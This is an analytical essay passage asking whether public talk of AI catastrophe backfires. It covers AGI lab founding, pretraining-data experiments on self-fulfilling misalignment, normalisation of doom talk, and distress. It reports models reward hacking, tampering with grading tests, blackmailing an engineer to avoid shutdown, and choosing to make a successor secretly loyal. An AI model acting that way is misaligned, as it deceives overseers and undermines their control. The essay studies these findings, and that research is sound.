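In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had, in his opinion, "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the post, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces, he credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding when the subject was "extremely outside the overton window", and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman probably enjoyed telling him this, because Yudkowsky had been criticising companies like OpenAI.

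*How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky influenced the investor Peter Thiel's early bets on AI, inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped connect the company with Thiel. But Hagey also recounts that Yudkowsky first wanted to hasten the arrival of superhuman AI and only later became known for warning against it. Some of the influence that people attribute to his warnings may therefore come from his earlier enthusiasm.

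The link between fear and competition is clearer at OpenAI. In February 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Elon Musk, in an email later disclosed in a lawsuit between them, that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that year. Several senior staff later left, partly over safety concerns, and founded Anthropic. Both groups thought the world would be safer with a careful developer in the lead, but each added another competitor to the race.

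It is much harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told Bloomberg that in 2014 people were afraid even to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI project. If so, few others would have tried to start one, and the handful of people the warnings inspired made a large difference. But Altman has an interest in remembering himself as brave. Google bought DeepMind that year, so at least one very rich company wasn't deterred. Neural networks had also begun to beat other methods at recognising images in 2012, and the large technology companies were hiring experts in them for ordinary commercial reasons.

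Suppose, to use invented figures, that without the warnings there was a 20% chance each year of someone founding a company like DeepMind. It would then have taken five years on average, or two if the chance was 50%. The progress in AI after 2012 must have raised the chance from year to year. So the warnings probably brought serious AGI companies forward by some years, but it isn't plausible that they are the only reason such companies exist.

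Even if warnings about AI led people to start AGI companies earlier, the result isn't necessarily worse. Some people in AI safety think that if DeepMind and OpenAI hadn't led the field, companies with no interest in the danger would have. Others reply that the founders' concern hasn't stopped them from racing. Someone who blames the warnings has to show that without them, AGI companies would have started later and been no more reckless than the existing ones.

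Altman's recollections suggest that in 2014 it was disreputable to say either that superhuman AI might kill everyone or that somebody could build it. Both claims sounded like science fiction, and a single taboo seems to have covered them, so people who made it respectable to worry about superintelligence could hardly avoid doing the same for attempts to build it.

It is mostly the first warnings about a danger that risk helping to bring it about. By 2026 people know AI is powerful without Yudkowsky's warnings, so keeping quiet about extinction now would do little to slow the companies down. Talk of s-risks should also attract fewer entrepreneurs, since investors don't want a machine that is good at threatening to torture digital minds. Keeping quiet would matter more for a dangerous technology that hardly anyone takes seriously yet.

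### Learning to misbehave

Developers first pretrain a language model on text, then train it to act as a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. In situations that post-training didn't cover, the model may fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how an AI would act. Many of the AIs in the pretraining text are villains in novels, and others are the scheming systems that safety researchers warn about.

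Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that warnings about misaligned AI could come true if models are trained on them. He said in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", but several groups have since tested it.

The first evidence came from Anthropic in January 2025. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tested two sets of fake documents. One set said that Claude often games its tasks to earn a high score, which researchers call reward hacking, and the other said that Claude never does. Neither set contained examples of the behaviour. The largest model's rate of reward hacking was 4.7% before this training, 9.1% after training on the first set, and 3.5% after training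 on the second set instead. Realistic post-training then removed the worst effects, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, but traces of milder ones sometimes remained.

Hu and colleagues used up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about one named model, which is far more concentrated than anything on the internet. Even so, some readers concluded that people should not share very new or surprising ideas about how AI might go wrong.

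A few months later Anthropic found an accidental case. Researchers had published about 150,000 transcripts of an experiment that gave a model a false story about its training, including an invented chicken company called Jones Foods. The transcripts got into the pretraining data of Claude Opus 4 without the instructions that explained the fiction. When asked how it was, an early version of the model sometimes generated reminders to itself to protect Jones Foods and play down animal welfare. Anthropic mostly trained this out, and judged it very unlikely that the transcripts had affected the model's behaviour more broadly. It also began marking published transcripts with a machine-readable string so that developers could exclude them from future training.

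### Four versions of the same model

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test that trained models from scratch. They used four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices, which made up about 1% of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

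The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second. The models chose the bad action this often:

| Text about AI in training | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
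|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary text about AI made the models worse, which is the part of the hypothesis most relevant to people who write warnings. But the filter removed news, fiction and technical articles as well as warnings, so the experiment can't show how much the warnings contributed. Adding billions of tokens about bad AIs made only a modest difference, and none on the second set of questions.

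Adding good examples helped much more than removing text. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good documents, the AI considers doing something harmful and then decides against it. The filtered model was trained on hardly any examples of such decisions, so it may not have recognised what was at stake.

All four models then had the same post-training. When they were also told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Strangely, the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour also ended up better than the ordinary one.

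These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer may act differently when carrying out a task.

### Does it happen in larger models?

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning systems. Before training the model to reason, OpenAI trained one version on about 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither.

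On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three came out in the expected order, though closer together. The differences mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversations, both sets of documents left the model at least as well behaved as no documents, and on one test the stories about bad AIs helped more. When the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools, there was no consistent difference. OpenAI's researchers don't have a good explanation, but they suggest that training on accounts of failures of either kind may make the issue more noticeable to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster later. If they are right, warnings might do some good as training data.

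In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic was more inclined to blame the internet for this, saying publicly that it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports.

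*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one test of sabotage, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had a different name, as if it were playing a character. Training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In related experiments, the improvement lasted through later training.

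That is good evidence that gaps in post-training let older habits show through. It is weaker evidence about where the habits came from, since a treatment can fix a problem without showing what caused it. Kutasov and colleagues say only that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. If they are right, novelists and screenwriters bear more responsibility for those expectations than safety researchers do.

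They also found that examples alone didn't help much. Training Claude on thousands of examples of an assistant refusing to do something unethical cut its rate of misbehaviour in such tests only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that documents discussing a model's intended values affected what it later learned from identical examples.

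The newest results give the most reason for scepticism. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 110 billion parameters on a made-up job, choosing ships for trading voyages. The largest model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of those examples (2%) instead showed money being chosen over the charter, the figure fell to 13%, even though the model endorsed the charter in conversation just as before.

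The same thing happened in reverse. A model that had read about dispatchers who put profit first chose profit 92% of the time, but only 46% of the time after training on a few examples that favoured the charter. A little later training can therefore outweigh a lot of earlier reading, whether good or bad. That is discouraging for anyone who hopes to make AI safe by having it read edifying stories, but fairly reassuring for anyone who worries about writing an alarming essay.

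### Silence, filtering or better examples?

The experiments give very little support for staying silent about dangers. Tice and colleagues had to add about 5.5 billion tokens about bad AIs to raise misbehaviour by 6 percentage points. A long essay has perhaps 7,000 tokens, roughly 1/800,000 of that amount. If the effect were proportional, the essay would raise the rate by less than a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, and by even less in a model trained on far more text. A famous essay gets copied and discussed, but on the same assumption even a thousand copies would add less than a hundredth of a point. The effect may not be proportional, however.

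Some readers had already told the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, to keep quiet for this reason. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that one more story is a tiny share of the training data and that post-training matters much more than pretraining. One commenter thought this too dismissive, because a model might still fall back on the characters it has read about in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic's later findings on blackmail suggest that the commenter had a point. But this is a reason for companies to cover more situations in training, and it would still apply if everyone stopped writing about AI.

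Transcripts that attribute words to a named model are worth filtering out of training data, as the Jones Foods episode showed. Tice and colleagues suggest also filtering out detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help it detect when it is being monitored. Removing all discussion of misbehaving AI is less attractive, because adding examples of good behavior worked better and didn't require it.

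Better examples look like the most promising of the three, especially when they explain the reasons for good behaviour. But they aren't reliable, given OpenAI's results and how easily Baines and colleagues overrode them. Writing such examples also requires somebody to describe how an AI might go wrong, so a company using this remedy would need the people who give the warnings.

Only AI companies can decide what their models are trained on. The AI Futures Project compares asking the public to stay silent to locking yourself in a self-driving car whose destination depends on everything people have ever written, then begging people not to mention Death Valley.

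## Does repeated talk make catastrophe seem acceptable?

Critics of frank discussion fear normalisation, in which people who constantly talk about a catastrophe come to see a prospect that once shocked them as ordinary or acceptable. Their horror might fade a little each time they hear about the danger. Specialists might develop terms that hardly refer to the victims. Or a disaster that respectable people discuss all day might start to look like something a sensible person could choose, or at least allow.

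Evidence that people feel less horror at catastrophe isn't by itself evidence that they would be more willing to tolerate it, because one can change without the other. For example, a doctor can stop feeling sick at the sight of blood and still think it's terrible for a patient to bleed to death.

### A year among nuclear strategists

*Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (Cohn, 1987) is the fullest account of normalisation from the inside. In the summer of 1984, Carol Cohn was one of 48 college teachers who attended a two-week workshop on nuclear weapons taught by leading civilian strategists. She then spent a year at the unnamed host university's centre for defence technology and arms control, which she calls one of the country's foremost in a shorter version of the paper, *Slick 'Ems, Glick 'Ems, Christmas Trees, and Cookie Cutters*. She went to lectures, talked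 to analysts, and interviewed graduate students at the beginning, middle and end of their training.

Cohn found many of the strategists charming and decent, but their language appalled her. A "clean bomb" was one that released more of its energy as blast and less as radiation. A "countervalue attack" meant burning cities, and the dead were "collateral damage". The crew of a Trident submarine called the part that held its 24 nuclear missiles "the Christmas tree farm". The strategists did use words for death, but mostly about weapons. They called it "fratricide" when one American warhead destroyed another.

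She had vowed to keep speaking ordinary English, but the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded when she did. Once she used their terms, they gave her long and informative answers, but she found she could no longer say what she thought. The nearest term to "peace" was "strategic stability", which referred to a balance of weapons. Though the men talked freely about killing millions of people, the word "peace" was taboo among them, because anyone who used it sounded like a soft-headed activist.

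The more Cohn used the language, the less nuclear war frightened her. She could talk about the weapons for days "without once thinking about the people who would be incinerated by them".

She doesn't think blunter words would have solved the problem. One of her examples is a magazine article about a world in which each missile carries a single warhead. An attacker needs about two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its silo. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each side starts with 1,000 missiles, and the attacker fires 800 and destroys 400. The attacker has 200 left and the victim has 600. The article concludes that "the aggressor ends up worse off than the aggressed". But 800 nuclear explosions have devastated the victim's country, while the attacker's is untouched. The conclusion makes sense only to someone who is counting missiles. Calling the dead "murdered" wouldn't help, because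 the calculation doesn't include them.

This is one observer's account, and she opposed the arms race before she arrived. She may have become less frightened partly because she learned something reassuring, such as how hard it is to find a submarine. But the language changed her even though she had prepared herself to resist it, and other newcomers told her that they too had stopped noticing it. Her study can't show whether any of this made a war more likely.

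### Numbers too large to feel

The psychologist Paul Slovic has a different explanation for calm about mass death. In *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), he argues that feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. In one experiment he describes, volunteers decided how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. When a disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. When it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000. By that standard, an institute would get the grant for saving 9,000 people from the smaller group but not for saving 90,000 from the larger one.

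Slovic compares this to the way people perceive light. The perceived strength ψ of a stimulus of size Φ roughly follows

ψ = Φ^β

where β is usually less than 1. In some studies of brightness β is 0.5, so a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If feelings about death had the same exponent, the extinction of 8 billion people would seem only ten times as bad as a disaster that killed 80 million. The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, trying to imagine a nuclear war, put it more simply: "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

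Slovic also thinks that compassion can shrink as the number of victims rises, perhaps from the second victim onwards. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, gave 168 Swedish students 70 kronor each for filling in a survey, then invited them to donate some of it. Students who read about one hungry child gave 24.5 kronor on average, and those who read about two gave 21.5. Other researchers have struggled to find this effect. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,003 Americans to closely repeat an earlier experiment on single victims and found no support for its result. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* also records a failed replication of a donation study that Slovic relied on. It is therefore doubtful that two victims move people less than one, though the experiment on medical grants doesn't depend on that claim.

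Even if Slovic is right about large numbers, he hasn't shown that repeated talk dulls feeling. The volunteers who wanted 100,000 lives saved in return for the money had not long been familiar with the disease. Someone who learns today that AI might kill everyone may feel little more than if they had learned it might kill 80 million people, and a taboo on the subject wouldn't make them feel it more.

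### Sixteen times

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) provides better evidence about repetition. In seven experiments with 3,301 participants, people judged a wrongdoing less severely after reading the same description of it several times. Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, then tested whether this also happens in daily life. For 15 days they sent 607 Americans five text messages a day with headlines about corporate misdeeds, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On the sixteenth day, participants rated eight headlines they had seen and eight new ones.

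On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the familiar wrongdoings 79.40 for how unethical they were and the new ones 80.85. That is a very small difference (0.12 standard deviations), about half the size of the effect in similar laboratory studies. Each additional view also mattered less than the one before. The fall in the rating was roughly

0.80 × ln(number of views)

or 2.2 points for a headline that someone had seen 16 times. If the same curve continued to 1,000 views, which nobody has tested, the fall would be 5.5 points. A researcher who had heard about extinction every working day for four years would then still find it about 93% as objectionable as on the first day.

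Reduced anger accounted for about two-thirds of the effect, and about a sixth came from the wrongdoings seeming less unusual. Of the findings in these experiments, the second is closest to the fear that discussing a disaster often will make it seem permissible, since people seem to treat what is common as more acceptable.

Repetition also made the headlines more believable. Every headline that participants rated for truth was false, but the average rating was 47 for new headlines and 51 for familiar ones. So people who hear every day that AI may kill everyone could come to think this more likely than their evidence justifies, while minding it slightly less.

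These experiments differ greatly from years of professional discussion. Participants reread one sentence about something a stranger had supposedly done, and they could do nothing about it. A researcher hears new arguments, disputes them, and may be able to prevent the disaster, which could keep the feeling from fading. On the other hand, Cohn's year of immersion affected her far more than a few text messages affected anyone in the experiment.

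### "So what's your p-doom?"

People in AI use the term p(doom) for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, usually human extinction. In December 2023, Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* called asking for someone's estimate a "morbid question" making the rounds in the technology industry. Nicole Levin, who works at an AI start-up, writes in *The doom scale* that someone asked for her p(doom) soon after she joined a conversation at a party in a San Francisco mansion. She had heard the question at many other gatherings as a casual conversation opener.

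Outsiders were much less relaxed about these estimates when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought them to a mass audience in September 2026. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

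Axios explains that inside a laboratory, a "10%" chance of catastrophe can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. That uncertainty is a good reason not to take the figure too literally, but it is little reason to be calm, because passengers wouldn't board a plane whose engineers had no idea whether it would crash.

The term p(doom) has the joking tone that Cohn noticed among the strategists, though it is hardly a euphemism like "collateral damage", since it refers to the chance that everyone dies. Cohn thought that joking about an idea let the strategists work with it when they might otherwise have rejected it. Asking people for their p(doom) also invites them to forecast AI's effects as they would the weather, even when they are helping to build AI, and they can answer "20%" without saying whether anybody should stop.

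*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that sharing a p(doom) is useful for people who have never heard the arguments, because an honest answer tells them how worried the speaker is. For conversations between people who already know the basics, it recommends discussing how the world might survive. If that is right, people who know the basics learn the least from hearing the number, though they ask for it most casually.

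### Dying with dignity

On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a post announcing that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had adopted a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but the pessimism was sincere. Yudkowsky thought that humanity was very likely doomed because nobody had a workable plan for aligning AI. He urged people to keep improving the odds anyway, and to measure their success by the log odds of survival,

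log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that humanity survives. On this scale, raising the chance from 0.1% to 0.2% is as great an achievement as raising it from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds. If you know what each plan would do to p, the scale never changes which plan is best, since whatever raises p also raises its log odds. What it changes is how a tiny improvement feels to the person who makes it.

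Some readers thought this was just what a pessimist needed. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* points out that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing at all, and may spend the day in bed or spend their salary on pleasure. Others thought the slogan would produce exactly that paralysis. The writer of *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* called the framing "demotivating and depressing" and doubted that it would help anyone like him or her to improve the odds. (In card games, an out is a card that could still win you the game.)

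Frequent talk of doom does not seem to have led MIRI to accept it. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reported that the institute had become even more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and that its new top priority was to inform the public and change policy. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later wrote a book demanding that the race stop. But MIRI's staff were unusually determined to begin with, and we are less likely to hear from readers who quietly gave up.

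### Did the talk cause the acceptance?

Companies whose own leaders give these odds continue to build more powerful systems, but numbness from years of discussion doesn't seem to be the reason. Sam Altman was already warning about superhuman AI when he co-founded OpenAI, long before people asked each other for their p(doom) at parties. He argued that someone else would build it anyway. A person could be terrified and still be convinced by that argument, so the companies' decision to go ahead can be explained without numbness.

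The calm inside AI companies could also come from who chooses to work there. Suppose 1,000 engineers hear that a technology has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and only 50 are willing to work on it. A visitor to the company that hires them would meet 50 people who seem untroubled by the risk, though nobody's feelings have changed.

In both cases the talk mostly exposed an existing acceptance, which was useful. Members of the public could object in 2026 only because insiders had stated the numbers openly.

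Talk may still help sustain the acceptance. An uneasy new employee who hears colleagues compare their odds of catastrophe over lunch learns that people can say "10%" and then go back to work. In the smoke-filled room, the other students' calm suggested that there was no fire. Colleagues at an AI company agree that there may be a danger, but their calm still suggests that it is all right to stay. A company could find out how much this matters by interviewing recruits in their first week and again after a year, much as Cohn did with graduate students.

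### Keeping the victims in the calculation

Careful work on terrible subjects requires some emotional distance. A surgeon who felt every patient's fear as strongly as the patient would probably operate badly, and few people could study famine for twenty years if it stayed as distressing as it was on the first day. Herman Kahn's defenders could make the same argument about his tables of nuclear war deaths. Cohn came away from her year with questions she says she couldn't have asked as an outsider, such as which people and institutions were responsible for the constant production of new weapons.

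Slovic's work strengthens this defence. If people can't feel a hundred million times as much for a hundred million victims as for one, only arithmetic can give a huge disaster its proper weight. In the experiment on medical grants, somebody who coldly counted lives would have funded the institute that saved 90,000 people. Slovic concludes that societies shouldn't rely on sympathy to stop mass murder, and that they need laws and institutions that require them to act.

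But the comparison with surgery holds only when the aim is still to help people. A surgeon can ignore a patient's distress for an hour because the operation is meant to help the patient. The article about single-warhead missiles neglected that kind of aim when it measured the outcome of a nuclear war by how many weapons each side had left. An AI company could make the same mistake if it measured its progress by its lead over competitors, even if every employee could quote a p(doom).

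People have tried several ways to keep victims in view. Slovic describes a rally at which campaigners piled 38,000 pairs of shoes in front of the US Capitol, one for each person killed by a handgun in a year. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, newspapers printed short biographies of the dead, about a dozen a day. *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers* reports that when newspapers published a photograph of the body of Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian refugee who had drowned, daily gifts to a Swedish Red Cross fund for Syrian refugees rose 55-fold. The drowning of 700 refugees the following May got far less attention.

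These methods are harder to use for extinction because there are no victims to photograph, and the repetition experiments suggest that a shocking image would lose some of its force if people saw it every week. It would be easier for people who give a p(doom) to also say what would lower it and what they are doing about it. Companies could also follow Slovic's advice about institutions and agree in advance on a level of risk at which they would stop training a model, so that they would have a reason to stop even if nobody felt afraid.

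## Does talk of catastrophe cause distress or violence?

People can also react too strongly to talk of catastrophe. Roko's basilisk gave someone at Yudkowsky's institute nightmares, and the Effective Altruism Foundation feared that a reader who held three particular beliefs might conclude that ending humanity would be good. Doctors have long had a similar worry that mentioning suicide to a vulnerable person might put the idea into their head. Researchers have tested this worry many times, which makes it the best available comparison.

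### Asking about suicide

In one survey of 103 family doctors in England, about a third thought asking about suicidal behaviour could induce thoughts of self-harm. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues (2014), in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?*, explain why this belief was hard to test. Before approving a study, ethics committees wanted evidence that it would not distress anyone, but researchers couldn't collect that evidence without approval.

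Dazzi and colleagues found 13 papers, published between 2001 and 2013, on whether asking people about suicidal thoughts increases those thoughts. None found a statistically significant increase. In one large trial, 1,172 high-school students answered questions about suicide and 1,170 did not. Two days later, the students who had answered were less distressed than the others.

An average can hide harm to individuals. In another study, 63 women with borderline personality disorder who had previously attempted suicide rated how suicidal they felt before and after each assessment. Their ratings rose in 16.4% of the 764 sessions and fell in 17.5%. Most of the women (77%) felt more suicidal after at least one session, so anyone looking only for bad reactions would have found many.

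Bad reactions also tend to pass. Researchers surveyed 1,043 parents, 666 of whom had lost a child to suicide. The questions upset 11% of the bereaved parents, but only two people in the whole study expected the effect to last.

A later review, *What's the harm in asking?*, combined eight studies that compared people who answered such questions with people who didn't, and again found no significant harm. *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, a letter objecting to Dazzi's conclusion, points out that nobody can rule out that a particular participant will die by suicide after taking part. That is true, but not asking carries a similar risk, since a patient could die because a nervous doctor avoided the question.

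Repeated questions may be harder on people than a single interview. For *Qualitative content analysis of reactivity effects and feasibility of ecological momentary assessments*, Spangenberg, Spahn and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had answered frequent survey prompts about suicidal thoughts over a long period. Some said a prompt had occasionally triggered or intensified such thoughts, though there was no evidence that the prompts had led anyone to act on them.

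### Celebrities and survivors

News reports can do harm. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined 14 studies and estimated that suicides rose by 13% in the weeks after the media reported a celebrity's suicide. When reports mentioned the celebrity's method, suicides by the same method rose by 30%, which suggests that people were imitating what they had read. The studies varied a lot, and journals may have been more likely to publish those that found an effect, so the true figures could be lower.

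Articles about suicide in general had no such effect. Each additional article was associated with a 0.2% rise, too small to distinguish from zero. Some kinds of article may still be harmful.

Other stories seem to protect people. In *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022) pooled six randomised trials with results from 569 vulnerable people. Some of them read or watched an account of someone getting through a suicidal crisis, and the rest saw something unrelated. The accounts reduced suicidal thoughts by 0.22 standard deviations, so the average person who saw one had fewer suicidal thoughts afterwards than about 59% of the comparison group. The accounts had no clear effect on willingness to seek help.

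Nieman Lab describes a song about surviving suicidal thoughts that was followed by a sharp increase in calls to a crisis line. The United States also had about 245 fewer suicides than in previous years, a fall of 5.5%, though other causes may have contributed.

How people talk about suicide matters more than whether they talk about it, so media guidelines advise journalists to leave out methods, avoid glorifying the death, and say where readers can get help. The Effective Altruism Foundation similarly advised against needlessly graphic descriptions of suffering.

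Research on suicide is only loosely comparable to discussion of AI risk or s-risks. A researcher who asks someone about suicide can listen to the answer and call for help, while someone who posts an essay about extinction never meets most of its readers. The harm from reports of celebrity suicides comes largely from imitation. Since readers can imitate an attack on an AI company but not human extinction, the guidelines for reporting on suicide probably apply more directly to news about attackers than to arguments about the danger of AI.

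### Fear of the future

Surveys of climate anxiety are more relevant. *Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. According to *How children make sense of climate change*, 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed".

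Avaaz, a campaigning organisation, paid for the survey and arranged the data collection but had no part in the analysis. Participants didn't know the topic when they started, so worry about it probably wasn't why they took part. But they judged for themselves, without a diagnosis, whether their feelings harmed their lives. *Hope and Fear* cites a 2023 survey of young American adults with similar results, in which 38% reported harm to their daily lives.

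None of this shows that talk caused the distress. Worry was generally greatest in poorer countries that climate change had affected more directly, and Portugal, which had suffered severe wildfires, was the most worried of the richer ones. Participants who thought governments were failing to respond were also more distressed. Caroline Hickman told the New Statesman (2021) that adults' failure to act scared children most, and that many disliked being patronised by adults about their concerns. After the results came out, young people from all over the world wrote to say that they "no longer feel alone", so hearing that others were frightened relieved at least some people. Those who found the survey depressing presumably had less reason to write.

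Fear of AI is now common too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. It was published on 30 September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation. People can be concerned without being distressed, however. Thriveworks' *Survey* (2026) found that one in four Americans felt anxious about AI, but Thriveworks sells therapy and has an interest in the subject. *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* (Coleman, 2026) reports that more people are taking such anxieties to therapists, though many of them may be worried about losing their jobs rather than about catastrophe.

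September's warnings may have changed public opinion less than the headlines suggest. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Hearing about extinction also doesn't seem to be enough to frighten people, because liberals and conservatives responded differently to the same public debate. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

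The computer engineer Bryan Cantrill thinks experts are spreading fear irresponsibly. In *The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026), he recalls that as a first-year student he and some friends ran into a room full of people writing term papers and shouted that a computer virus was spreading. People screamed, pulled out cables and lost their work. When the friends explained it was a joke, some people refused to believe them. Cantrill argues that because the public has to trust experts on technology, experts should be most careful when they raise an alarm. He adds that Coxon had no expertise in biological weapons or critical infrastructure.

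Cantrill and his friends knew there was no virus, whereas Coxon and Evan Hubinger apparently believe what they say. An expert who sincerely believes there is a 10% chance of extinction can avoid alarming people only by misleading them. But Cantrill is right that fear can outlast a correction, and that listeners may mistake a large number of frightened experts for independent evidence. Both are reasons for experts to explain a frightening estimate when they give it.

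### Psychosis and secrecy

Jessica Taylor worked as a researcher at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, until 2017, and had a psychotic episode that year. In a 2021 LessWrong essay, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she recalled believing that she was intrinsically evil and had destroyed much of the world with demonic powers. She thought the culture around MIRI and the closely connected Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, had contributed to the episode.

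Frightening ideas were part of that culture. Taylor's colleagues believed that AI might soon kill everyone and that their own work might decide whether it did. But she also complained about secrecy. MIRI told researchers not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. People worried that an ordinary conversation about AI could hasten the disaster. Someone in that position could plausibly come to overestimate the power of their own thoughts and have few people to check them with.

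Other people who knew the organisations thought she made them sound much worse than they were. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, put more of the blame on a social circle outside MIRI that he said encouraged people to distrust institutions and take psychedelic drugs. Taylor disputed his version, and Alexander qualified it after speaking to the man he had placed at the centre of the circle.

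Psychosis is common enough that a single case in a community is weak evidence that talk of catastrophe caused it. About 3% of people have an episode at some point in their lives, often as young adults, so a community of 1,000 would have around 30 cases on average, whatever its members discussed. Talk of catastrophe can still affect what a person's delusions are about, and perhaps how long they go without help.

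If Taylor is right about the causes, her case counts against secrecy at least as much as against talk of catastrophe. A person who fears they have destroyed the world needs somebody to tell them why they haven't. That is difficult if the person thinks explaining the fear would be dangerous. LessWrong's ban on discussing the basilisk had the same drawback.

### Does despair fulfil itself?

People who expect a terrible future might stop working to prevent it, which would make it more likely. In an invented example, a campaign to make AI safer will succeed only if ten people each give it a month of work, and each of them thinks success would be worth three months of work. Someone who sees a 60% chance that the other nine will join expects a benefit worth 1.8 months (0.6 × 3), which is more than the month they would give, so they join. Someone who sees a 20% chance expects a benefit worth only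 0.6 months, so they don't. If all ten are this pessimistic, nobody joins, the campaign fails, and each of them concludes that their pessimism was justified.

But the harm in this example comes from despair about other people. If a warning convinces the same ten pessimists that the danger is twice as bad, success becomes worth six months to each of them. Even a 20% chance of success is then worth 1.2 months, so they all join. A warning can therefore lead to action or despair, depending on whether it raises people's sense of the stakes more than it lowers their confidence that anything will work.

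Studies have linked climate anxiety to both more action and less. In a British survey, *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* found that people concerned about climate change were more likely to be anxious about it and, in turn, more likely to act. *Decoding the Public’s Real-Time Emotional and Cognitive Responses to the Changing Climate* cites another study in which more anxious people did less, apparently because they felt less able to make a difference. *Psychometric properties of the German Hogg Eco-Anxiety scale* notes that some researchers speculate that people with moderate anxiety act more than those with very little or a great deal.

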